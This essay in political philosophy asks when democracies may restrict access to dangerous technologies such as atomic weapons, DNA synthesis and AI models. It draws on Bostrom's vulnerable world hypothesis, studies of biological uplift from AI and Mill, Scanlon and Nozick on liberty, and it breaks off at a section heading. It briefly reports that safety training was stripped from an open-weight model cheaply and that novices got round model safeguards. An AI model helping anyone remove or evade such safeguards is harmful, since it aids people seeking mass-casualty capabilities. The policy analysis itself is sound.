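# When may a democracy restrict access to dangerous technologies? Freedom and the prevention of catastrophic misuse by small groups

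## What is restricted, and what makes a restriction legitimate

Democracies forbid or limit access to some technologies because one person or a small group could use them to kill or ruin very many others. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. U.S. federal law makes it a crime for anyone, inside or outside the country, to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon, except in the government's own weapons work. The law applies whatever the owner intends, so a collector who kept a warhead in a vault and never meant to use it would still face at least 25 years in prison, and hardly anyone thinks this is unjust.

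The same reasoning now applies to tools that millions of people use for good ends. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA for ordinary medical research, but someone could also order it to build a pathogen. Beneficial and harmful uses overlap even more with AI. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers, with access narrowing as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow. Anyone could use small teaching models, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses could use stronger ones, but would have to register and prove their identity as capability rises. Frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, would go only to vetted organisations, with a record of every use.

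American law bans private atomic weapons outright, but only requires a licence for reactors and plants that produce nuclear material, which have civilian uses. Running such a facility without a licence ordinarily carries at most ten years in prison, well under the minimum sentence for a weapon. Nearly everyone accepts a ban on something with no innocent private use, but most of the technologies now in dispute, such as chatbots, are more like reactors. Agreement on banning atomic weapons therefore leaves open how far to restrict them.

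### Restricting before harm and punishing after it

An access restriction is a rule or practice that stops some people from obtaining or using a technology before they have done any harm with it. A company that screens its customers is restricting access, just as a law would. The gatekeeper is the official, agency or company that decides who gets access. The danger here is a small-group catastrophe, in which one person or a few people cause harm on a scale once possible only for states.

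Criminal law mostly punishes people after they do harm, rather than restricting what they can obtain. Shops sell kitchen knives to strangers, and courts punish the rare buyer who stabs someone. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" that shows where a society can intervene. Someone acquires the means to do harm, the misuse causes damage, and the authorities respond. Identity checks on customers work at the start of the chain, labels on fake images limit the damage once the images are circulating, and prosecution comes at the end.

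A prison sentence for owning a warhead punishes possession, so it belongs with the access restrictions. The sentences in the U.S. Code fit this reading. Possession brings at least 25 years, using the weapon or threatening to use it brings at least 30, and life is mandatory if somebody dies. Causing a death therefore adds comparatively little to the sentence for possession. By the time a court could impose the life sentence, the law would already have failed at its main purpose. Congress set these minimums only in 2004; until then the ordinary maximum for a violation was ten years.

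Punishment is not enough here, because it deters only people who fear it and cannot restore a destroyed city. Access to some technologies also cannot be withdrawn once it is given. For example, anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model and run it without the developer's permission. Toh and Jain point out that once someone has a copy, the developer can no longer monitor it, patch it or cut it off. Safeguards built into the model may not last either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from an older Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

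Restricting access in advance also does harm, nearly all of it to innocent people. A restriction may reduce good uses more than bad ones, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene.

How much liberty people lose when a dangerous technology is restricted depends partly on luck. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, discusses an idea from recent philosophy that if nuclear weapons had been easier to make, societies would have found it far harder to control them in keeping with their present values. The ban on private warheads limits liberty so little partly because bomb material is scarce and hard to handle. Kembery worries that AI is moving away from models that need huge, visible data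 centres and towards small ones that regulators cannot easily see.

### Legitimacy, justice and popularity

Reasonable people will continue to disagree about whether a given restriction is wise. Sand (2026), in *Where to Political Philosophy of Technology?*, begins political thinking about technology from the fact that some matters need a decision despite such disagreement, because everyone does worse without one. Access to dangerous technology fits this description closely. Waiting for agreement leaves the technology open to all, which is what one side wanted. Some people will therefore live under a rule they think mistaken, and they can ask what entitles anyone to impose it on them. Legitimacy is a government's entitlement to impose a rule on people, including those who disagree with it.

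A rule can be legitimate without being just. On John Rawls's view, one of several described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), legitimacy demands less than justice, so unjust institutions can still have the standing to coerce. Suppose a licensing law for DNA synthesis turns away a competent amateur biologist whom a wiser law would have admitted. The amateur can complain of injustice, but the agency may still have had the right to apply the law. Philosophers disagree about whether just institutions are always legitimate. Rawls held that they are, but the republican theorist Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just order in the wrong way. On Pettit's view, a minister who barred exactly the dangerous people by secret decree would be acting illegitimately.

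Popular support does not make a restriction legitimate either. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" descriptively, for a regime whose subjects believe in its authority. That belief helps to explain why people obey, but it does not show that they should. A frightened majority might support a rule that barred every immigrant from microbiology, but its support would not make the rule any more legitimate.

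Williams (2022), in *The Problem of Political Credibility*, argues that a legitimate government may not last if the public has no way of becoming reasonably confident that it is legitimate. This is a serious problem for restrictions on dangerous technology, because officials sometimes cannot publish the evidence of a danger without spreading the danger. Williams proposes judging legitimacy by whether a government keeps a mutually beneficial peace, which citizens can observe, rather than by whether its decisions promote justice. This standard is lenient, since a quite unfair restriction could still meet it.

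On a purely procedural account, a restriction is legitimate if the right process produced it, such as open debate followed by a fair vote. Proceduralists argue that citizens share no standard for judging outcomes, so they can rely only on a fair method. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. Proceduralists reply that voting has a kind of fairness that a coin toss lacks; Thomas Christiano, for one, holds that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. This reply is good, but it should trouble pure proceduralists, because if equality is what gives a vote its authority, a majority can still violate equality through a properly conducted vote.

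On a substantive account, a rule's legitimacy depends on what it does, and above all on whether it respects people's rights. Rawls's test is whether all reasonable citizens could accept the reasons for using coercive power. Other versions look to results, and these can count against democracy itself. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter, with climate change and pandemics in mind, have both asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing. Peter doubts that knowledge alone often settles a political decision. There is more reason for that doubt with catastrophes caused by small groups, because there are so few past cases to learn from.

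Many philosophers judge legitimacy by both procedure and substance, with good reason. A statute that barred members of one religion from laboratories would be illegitimate however large the majority behind it. A secret order that barred only convicted poisoners would also be illegitimate, because nobody outside the ministry could check whom it barred. The ban on private atomic weapons does well on both counts. Congress enacted it in a public statute and has amended it several times, it applies to "any person", and it does not interfere with ordinary pursuits.

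### Two ideas of freedom

Freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, means being free to the extent that nobody stops you from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that defenders of this view usually count everything a person could do, whether or not the person wants to do it, because otherwise slaves could free themselves by learning to be content. By that count, the ban on atomic weapons takes a freedom from everybody, including people who would never want a warhead. That loss is real but hardly matters, but a ban on a general-purpose AI model would take away things that people do every day.

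Freedom as non-domination, which Pettit named in 1997, means being free to the extent that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. On this view, your freedom depends on how laws and institutions are set up, not on the goodwill of powerful people.

The two ideas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose people have no political rights but are mostly left alone by the imperial power that rules them. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. They are now less free if freedom is non-interference, but more free if it is non-domination, because the empire could have treated them however it liked at any time and their own government cannot.

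The same distinction applies to access to technology. A company may let everyone use its AI model while keeping the power to shut anyone out at any time, for any reason. Nobody is interfering with the users, but they depend on the company's will. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who defend open-weight models on roughly this ground, as protection against a reversal in corporate strategy. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal would interfere with more people than the company does, but it might dominate fewer.

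### Wide access and democratic control

Opponents of access restrictions often say that a powerful technology should be "democratised". The word can mean giving everyone access to the technology or giving citizens a say over who has access, and these goals can conflict. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that AI researchers mostly use the word to mean access, without any shared understanding of how it relates to democracy.

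*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratisation": democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance. More or fewer people can use AI, develop it or profit from it. Governance means deciding who gets to do these things, and a public that governs may decide that fewer people should. The paper's examples of earlier choices to restrict access are legal limits on certain medicines, treaty restrictions on nuclear weapons and the regulation of hazardous laboratories. A restriction on access can thus result from democratic control, and the people it protects can still benefit from the technology. For example, software that searches for new drugs can also find new toxins, but if only licensed researchers run it, everyone can still take the drugs.

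Wide access may not change who controls a technology. When a company rents out a large model, users get the service but the owner keeps control, as *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) points out. Open weights do give users control of their own copies, but one company usually decides to release them on behalf of everyone who will live with the consequences. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, defended open release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". His own company was also unelected, and Seger and colleagues observe that his argument left open who should make such an important decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) aims to reduce unilateral decisions of this kind, whether to release or to restrict, and looks for principled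 methods of collective choice about AI.

Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance takes precedence over wide access wherever the two conflict. This is hard to dispute as a point about the word "democratic", but it needs a limit as a guide to legitimacy, because a majority can vote to deny access to people it merely dislikes, and the vote would not make that rule respect their rights. Kembery warns that over-regulation can centralise power and so damage the liberal democratic values it was supposed to serve. It also matters who exercises the public's say. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes and a standards body set the tiers instead of the companies, which gives the decision to experts and leaves citizens in control only if they control those experts.

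### The questions in order

Anyone judging a particular restriction has to answer the following questions in order, because a clear "no" to the first makes the rest unnecessary.

1. Could one person or a few really cause a catastrophe with this technology?
2. Is the danger grave and likely enough to justify limiting people who have done no harm?
3. Who controls the gatekeeper, and can someone whom the gatekeeper refuses contest the decision?
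4. What does the state's duty to protect its citizens add, and where does that duty stop?
5. Who may decide when reasonable citizens dispute the danger?
6. Which is the mildest control that would work?
7. Can the state enforce that control without creating a greater danger than the one it prevents?

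## Establishing that small groups could cause a catastrophe

As far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had a nuclear weapon, and none has killed on the scale of a world war. The case for expecting a small-group catastrophe therefore rests partly on argument about technologies that do not exist yet. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known version of this argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and that we could not uninvent it if we did.

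### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have followed if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stay silent he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread it. Others would have found it independently, and before long any inventive science student could have done so. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, some out of hatred or delusion and others out of curiosity.

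Bostrom generalises from this "easy nukes" story. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something illegal, even if nearly everyone opposes it. States also cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate. Finally, people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

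A technology can be very dangerous without being very easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If they could instead spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His policy conclusions, which include far-reaching surveillance, are conditional, and he leaves their drawbacks almost entirely aside. He also describes black balls that have nothing to do with small groups, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, and restricting private access would not protect against those.

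A democracy does not need the hypothesis to justify a restriction. An attack that killed a million people would fall short of Bostrom's threshold by a factor of more than a thousand, but it would still be a catastrophe worth considerable effort to prevent. The hypothesis would also not be enough by itself. Even if it is true, the technology that would devastate civilization may not be DNA synthesis or any particular AI model, so a government has to show that the technology it wants to restrict is dangerous.

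### How the risk depends on the number of people with access

Suppose that N people have access to a technology, and that each of them has a yearly chance q of causing a catastrophe with it. One person gets through one year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − q. If people act independently, all N of them get through T years with probability (1 − q) raised to the power NT, which for small q is almost exactly exp(−NqT). The risk of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

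risk = 1 − exp(−NqT)

| People with access (N) | Yearly chance per person (q) | Expected catastrophes in ten years (NqT) | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The case for the restriction depends on q, which nobody has measured. If q is one in 100 million, cutting access from 10 million people to 100,000 makes a likely catastrophe unlikely. If q is one in a trillion, the same cut takes the technology away from 9.9 million people to remove a risk of one in ten thousand.

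We can split q into the share of people who want a catastrophe and the chance that such a person causes one in a given year. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If one in a million does, and each has a 1% chance a year of trying and succeeding, then q is one in 100 million. If that chance is only one in a million, q is one in a trillion. Two advisers who agree on how many people want a catastrophe could therefore still choose values of q from the first and last rows of the table.

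Averaging over the uncertainty about q does not get rid of the problem, because the average depends mostly on the upper limit chosen for q. Suppose an adviser knows only that q lies between one in a trillion and one in a million, and treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely. The average ten-year risk is then about 38% with 10 million users and about 6% with 100,000. If the adviser instead rules out anything above one in 100 million, the figure for 10 million users drops to about 9%, because nearly all of the original average came from the top of the range.

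The formula also wrongly treats people as independent and interchangeable. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give other people the idea, which would raise q. A restriction helps only if it keeps out dangerous people. A screening rule that turned away 9.9 million harmless users but admitted the few dangerous ones would cut N a hundredfold without changing the risk.

### Whether anyone would want to

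Hardly anyone wants mass death. Most terrorists want things like territory or a change of policy, which killing people indiscriminately across the world would not get them. States can sometimes deter such groups or bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and there is some reason to think they would be worse at organising it. People also seem able to do far more damage already than they do.

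Bostrom argues from the law of large numbers that however foolish or wicked an action is, some small fraction of people would choose it, out of revenge, nihilism, mental illness or curiosity. He points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and to al-Qaeda. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. These cases show that such people exist and can sometimes organise and raise money, but not how common they are. Bostrom suggests one in a million as a plausible figure, which would mean about 8,000 people worldwide, but no survey or count supports it.

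He also argues that reducing the number of such people would help only modestly. Nobody knows whether it would take one willing user or many thousands to devastate civilisation with a future technology, so halving the residual would seldom bring it below the number needed. Bostrom guesses that this would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

Known cases of AI misuse offer little evidence of apocalyptic motives. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes cases it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Some were in biology. Those cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm, according to Engadget's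 *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. This evidence is weak reassurance, because a company sees only its own users and a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary one. The objection from motive is a good reason to think that q is small, but it does not show that q is small enough when millions of people have access.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

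Progress also helps defenders. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay replying to Bostrom, argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could reduce the harm from bioterrorism without anyone having to monitor laboratories. If every danger has an antidote, the antidote is more likely to come first when more people are inventing at once. When the weapon comes first, faster progress shortens the wait for the antidote. If research goes twice as fast, a ten-year wait becomes five years. On this view, a clumsy restriction can do harm because it delays antidotes along with weapons.

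The argument works only if the antidote exists and people survive until it is in use. Bostrom thinks there may never be a defence against nuclear weapons, in which case speed would not help. The essay adds that states caused all the man-made disasters closest to Bostrom's threshold. This is a strong reason to be careful about how much power a government gets in the name of safety, but it is much weaker evidence about small groups, since they have never had comparable weapons.

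Computer security is a good place to see how attackers are faring against defenders, because both use AI models there. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using a kind of software, first meant for testing defences, that lets AI models carry out much of an attack by themselves. It works faster than a human attacker, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. But the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026), and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

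That is evidence of more crime, as are most of the other figures. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The number covers only people the company caught and does not measure the damage they did. Some of the most serious attacks come mainly from states rather than small groups. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity and water, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

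Defenders have gained too. Large software providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Even so, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders cannot simply copy the attackers' use of AI. One likely reason is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a mistake by a defender's AI could break the network it protects, such as a hospital's.

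KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. Of the findings, this comes closest to showing a path to catastrophe. In response, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells every organisation to reconsider its risk. Anthropic had already said in September that lone individuals could create threats that were impossible a year earlier, as the broadcaster WDBO reported. The test result and Anthropic's warning are reasons to expect small groups to attempt bigger attacks, but neither shows that a small group could keep a country's power off for months. Even an outage that long would fall well short of Bostrom's economic threshold.

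### How far AI shortens the path to a biological weapon

A biological attack requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and enough time unnoticed, as well as the right tool or information. Lacking any one of these is enough to stop it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. Lone actors get information and help with troubleshooting, but physical work still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same help because they can pool skills and equipment.

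Some biologists think this is too comforting. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at the biosecurity group SecureBio. Researchers have tried to test this expert judgement with trials of what novices can do.

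Early trials found little advantage in using a chatbot. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found at most a mild gain from GPT-4 over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a chatbot. Both results, reported by Chan and colleagues, involve models that are now long out of date.

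With newer models, novices do much better on biology problems that can be solved on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of these problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might gain more. However, the study did not test laboratory work.

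The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. For eight weeks they attempted tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the weak result.

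So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had an easier task than an attacker would in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

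*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, held the novices back. It reanalyses participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting past an early planning step, but the reanalysis found that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count. Nobody can know whether the other 27 would have failed even with a workable plan. But the models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

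Developers have begun running such tests before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Reflection compared its new model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, as planning aids for novices. The comparison is sensible because a new model adds danger only to the extent that it is more capable than what people can already get. The trial provides only limited evidence, since it covered a single pathogen, involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance.

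Unlike the crime figures, the biological studies concern a path to catastrophe, but they measure how much AI multiplies q, not q itself. Suppose AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task. With 10 million users, the ten-year risk would rise from 63% to 75% if q started at one in 100 million, and from 0.01% to 0.014% if it started at one in a trillion. Even a fourfold gain is small beside the ten-thousandfold gap between those starting points. The multiplier could be far larger for someone held back by a single obstacle, and none of these trials was designed to find such people. Nobody can measure q directly by experiment, because that would mean recruiting people who want to commit mass murder and seeing how many succeed. A government that restricts AI because of biological weapons therefore has to justify its decision when the risk could be anywhere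 from negligible to intolerable.

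## Testing the restriction against liberal principles

Nobody knows how likely a small-group catastrophe is, but nearly everyone an access restriction stops will be innocent. Liberals think a state needs a particular kind of reason before it stops adults from doing what they want. The classic account of that reason is the harm principle, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Even harm to others does not always justify force, since whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, and nobody thinks the law should step in.

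It is unclear how the harm principle applies to access restrictions, because buying a poison or a length of synthetic DNA harms nobody. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* compares two readings. The narrower one lets the state interfere only with conduct that causes harm, or at least belongs to a type that tends to cause it, while the wider one also allows interference with harmless conduct if that prevents harm. The paper finds that Mill did not always target the person who does the damage. He would have punished a policeman for being drunk on duty, and he wanted tougher law against receivers of stolen goods, because without them nobody could steal for a living. But the policeman and the receiver both contribute to the harm, whereas a medical researcher whose DNA order the law delays contributes nothing to it. Only the wider reading clearly permits that delay, and it does not settle how much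 interference she should have to accept.

### The sale of poisons

The last chapter of *On Liberty* discusses restrictions on the sale of poisons. Mill treats them as a question about the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state would be right to ban it. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and restrictions aimed at murderers would hinder these buyers too. Mill accepts that governments should prevent crimes as well as punish them, but he thinks they are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent, because an official could truthfully describe almost anything a free person does as making some crime easier.

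Mill then argues that a warning label takes away no liberty, since no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. A compulsory medical certificate would take away a good deal, because it would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get, even for people with a legitimate use for the poison. He prefers a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact type and quantity of poison, and the buyer's answer when asked what it is for. If the buyer has no prescription, the law might also require a witness.

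The idea comes from Jeremy Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence", and it resembles the signatures and witnesses that the law requires for a contract. The register stops almost nobody from buying, though innocent buyers give up a few minutes and some privacy. A buyer who goes on to poison someone has already left evidence, including a stated purpose that may turn out to be a lie, and so has much less hope of getting away with it.

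A register works for poison because most poisoners want to escape punishment, and because one it fails to stop usually kills only a few people. Neither is true of the apocalyptic residual and the weapons they might use, so a register would deter them no better than the threat of prison does.

A register could still help if somebody read it in time. Mill says that officials who see a person evidently preparing a crime may step in before it happens. If DNA suppliers pooled their records, they could notice a customer buying the pieces of a dangerous virus from several companies. But this would require watching every customer, nearly all of them innocent, which is a greater loss of liberty than Mill was prepared to accept for poisons.

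Mill accepted stricter rules for particular people. He thought the law could punish someone convicted of drunken violence for getting drunk again, while leaving other drinkers alone. He opposed cutting the number of pubs to make drink harder to get, since this would inconvenience everybody because of the few who misuse it, and he considered a tax for the same purpose a partial ban. The parallel with dangerous technology is imperfect, because Mill was thinking mainly of the harm drinkers do to themselves, but his point about taxes still applies. A government that raised the price of an AI model to keep dangerous people from using it would exclude the poor and still admit dangerous people who could pay.

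### Giving people reasons and giving them means

Much of what an attacker could get from an AI model is information, and liberals give information special protection that they don't give to substances such as poison. Many of them think the state may not silence a speaker merely because the speech might persuade somebody to do harm.

In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon tested that protection with a hypothetical case. An inventor who hates humanity discovers how anyone can easily make nerve gas in a kitchen, and wants to publish the recipe. Scanlon thought the law could stop him from handing out the recipe just as it could stop him from handing out the gas. But publishing a recipe is an act of expression, so a defender of free speech has to explain why the law may prevent it.

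Scanlon explains that the recipe gives people the means to act rather than reasons for acting. A pamphlet in praise of mass murder tries to persuade readers that it is worth doing, while the recipe helps readers who already wanted to do it. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Scanlon’s “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”*, give the rule he built on this distinction, which is that a state may never justify restricting speech by arguing that it would give people false beliefs or persuade them that harmful acts are worth performing. People who think for themselves could not accept the authority of a state that decided which arguments they were fit to hear, but they could accept one that kept the recipe from them, because nobody needs to know how to make nerve gas to decide whether using it is wrong.

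The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. MIT OpenCourseWare describes an adviser who tells a bank robber that a certain bank has lax security. This information gives the robber both a reason to choose that bank and a means of robbing it. Similarly, someone who learns how easy a massacre would be might for the first time think seriously about committing one. Scanlon's rule can handle such cases because it protects speech only where persuasion is the sole link between the speech and the harm, and a working recipe also provides the means to cause the harm.

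But ordinary science also does more than persuade. A chemistry textbook, for example, gives readers the means to do things. Scanlon did not think the state could ban everything his rule leaves unprotected; it would still have to weigh what readers lose. Scanlon (2011), in *Comment on Shiffrin’s Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, describes the right to free speech as a limit on government necessary to protect certain important values. A textbook regularly serves such values, but instructions for making nerve gas at home hardly do.

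An AI model supplies both reasons and means, sometimes in the same conversation. One user can ask it whether a war is just, and another why an experiment failed. If the developer blocks help with making dangerous viruses, users remain free to think and argue about anything. They would be less free to do so if they lost the whole model. Scanlon's theory rests on the listener's interest in hearing, so it applies whether or not an AI system has a right to speak. His distinction between reasons and means therefore favours narrow filters over exclusion, provided the filters work.

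### What a state owes the innocent people it stops

Suppose that one user in a million would cause a catastrophe if they could, the figure Bostrom found plausible. A model with 10 million users would then have about ten such users. Suppose also that a screening test catches all ten and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Even this test, which is far better than any that exists, would turn away about 100,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for each dangerous one. No court would convict a defendant on those odds. Refusing someone access is much milder than imprisoning them, but the people refused still lose something because of what strangers might do.

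One alternative would be to let people take risks and make them pay for any damage. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) explains why this is not enough for some harms. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid even if you think the price is fair. Everyone else who hears of the arrangement will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate the people whose arms he never breaks. Money may also not make up for an injury, and the person who caused it may be unable to pay. All of this applies to a catastrophe caused by a small group, so a state may forbid people to cause one.

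Access to a technology creates only a risk of catastrophe, however, and Nozick admits he has no principled way to say how much risk violates a person's rights. He considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding anything above a fixed amount. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no obvious place to set that amount. For dangerous technologies, the expected harm is also unknown. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and each life is valued at $10 million, a user with a one in 100 million chance a year of causing it creates $100,000 of expected damage a year. If the chance is one in a trillion, the figure is $10. An insurer could not set a premium from so wide a range, and any premium would charge innocent users for a danger that comes from a few others.

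Nozick also discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on one another, since each gains the freedom to do risky things in return. This standard might permit too much risk. With 10 million users and the higher of those two chances, the world could expect one catastrophe with a million deaths every ten years. Each person's chance of dying in it would be about one in 8,000 over the decade, roughly an American's chance of dying on the roads in one year. That looks normal by Fried's standard, but a theory that counts only individual risk leaves out that a million deaths at once could empty a city or bring down a government.

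The argument about fear fits the problem better. Nozick points out that many acts can each be too safe to worry anyone, yet together frighten everybody. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, so someone has to decide which are valuable enough to allow. His examples are mining and railways, which a society may permit even though they endanger passers-by no less than some forms of Russian roulette would. AI models and DNA synthesis have a strong claim to be permitted because so many people benefit from them. But this is a collective judgement about benefits, which does not follow from individual rights alone.

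Nozick's most useful suggestion is that the people a ban makes safer might have to compensate those it restricts. Any given epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. The law cannot tell in advance which drivers will be harmless, and Nozick asks why the harmless ones should "bear the full burden of our inability". The people who become safer could, for example, pay for the epileptics' taxis. They would not owe compensation to everyone they restrict. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and neighbours need not pay a factory to give up a dangerous process. The cases seem to differ in how ordinary and important the forbidden activity is to the person who loses it.

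On this view, the public owes an amateur biologist something for giving up a DNA synthesiser, but owes a collector nothing for giving up a warhead. Money would often be the wrong remedy. Supervised time in a public laboratory could help the biologist continue working, much as taxis help an epileptic who is barred from driving get around. An AI company could offer a refused user a more limited version of the model, or a quick way to prove a legitimate need. Such compensation makes most sense when a restriction singles out a few people, because when it applies to everyone, the people receiving the money would also be the ones paying it.

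Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's wider attempt to reconcile a minimal state with natural rights fails at every step. Someone who already accepts that a state can be legitimate can still keep the demand for compensation, because it is a reasonable test of whether a law is fair to the people it restricts.

### Weapons that nobody can aim

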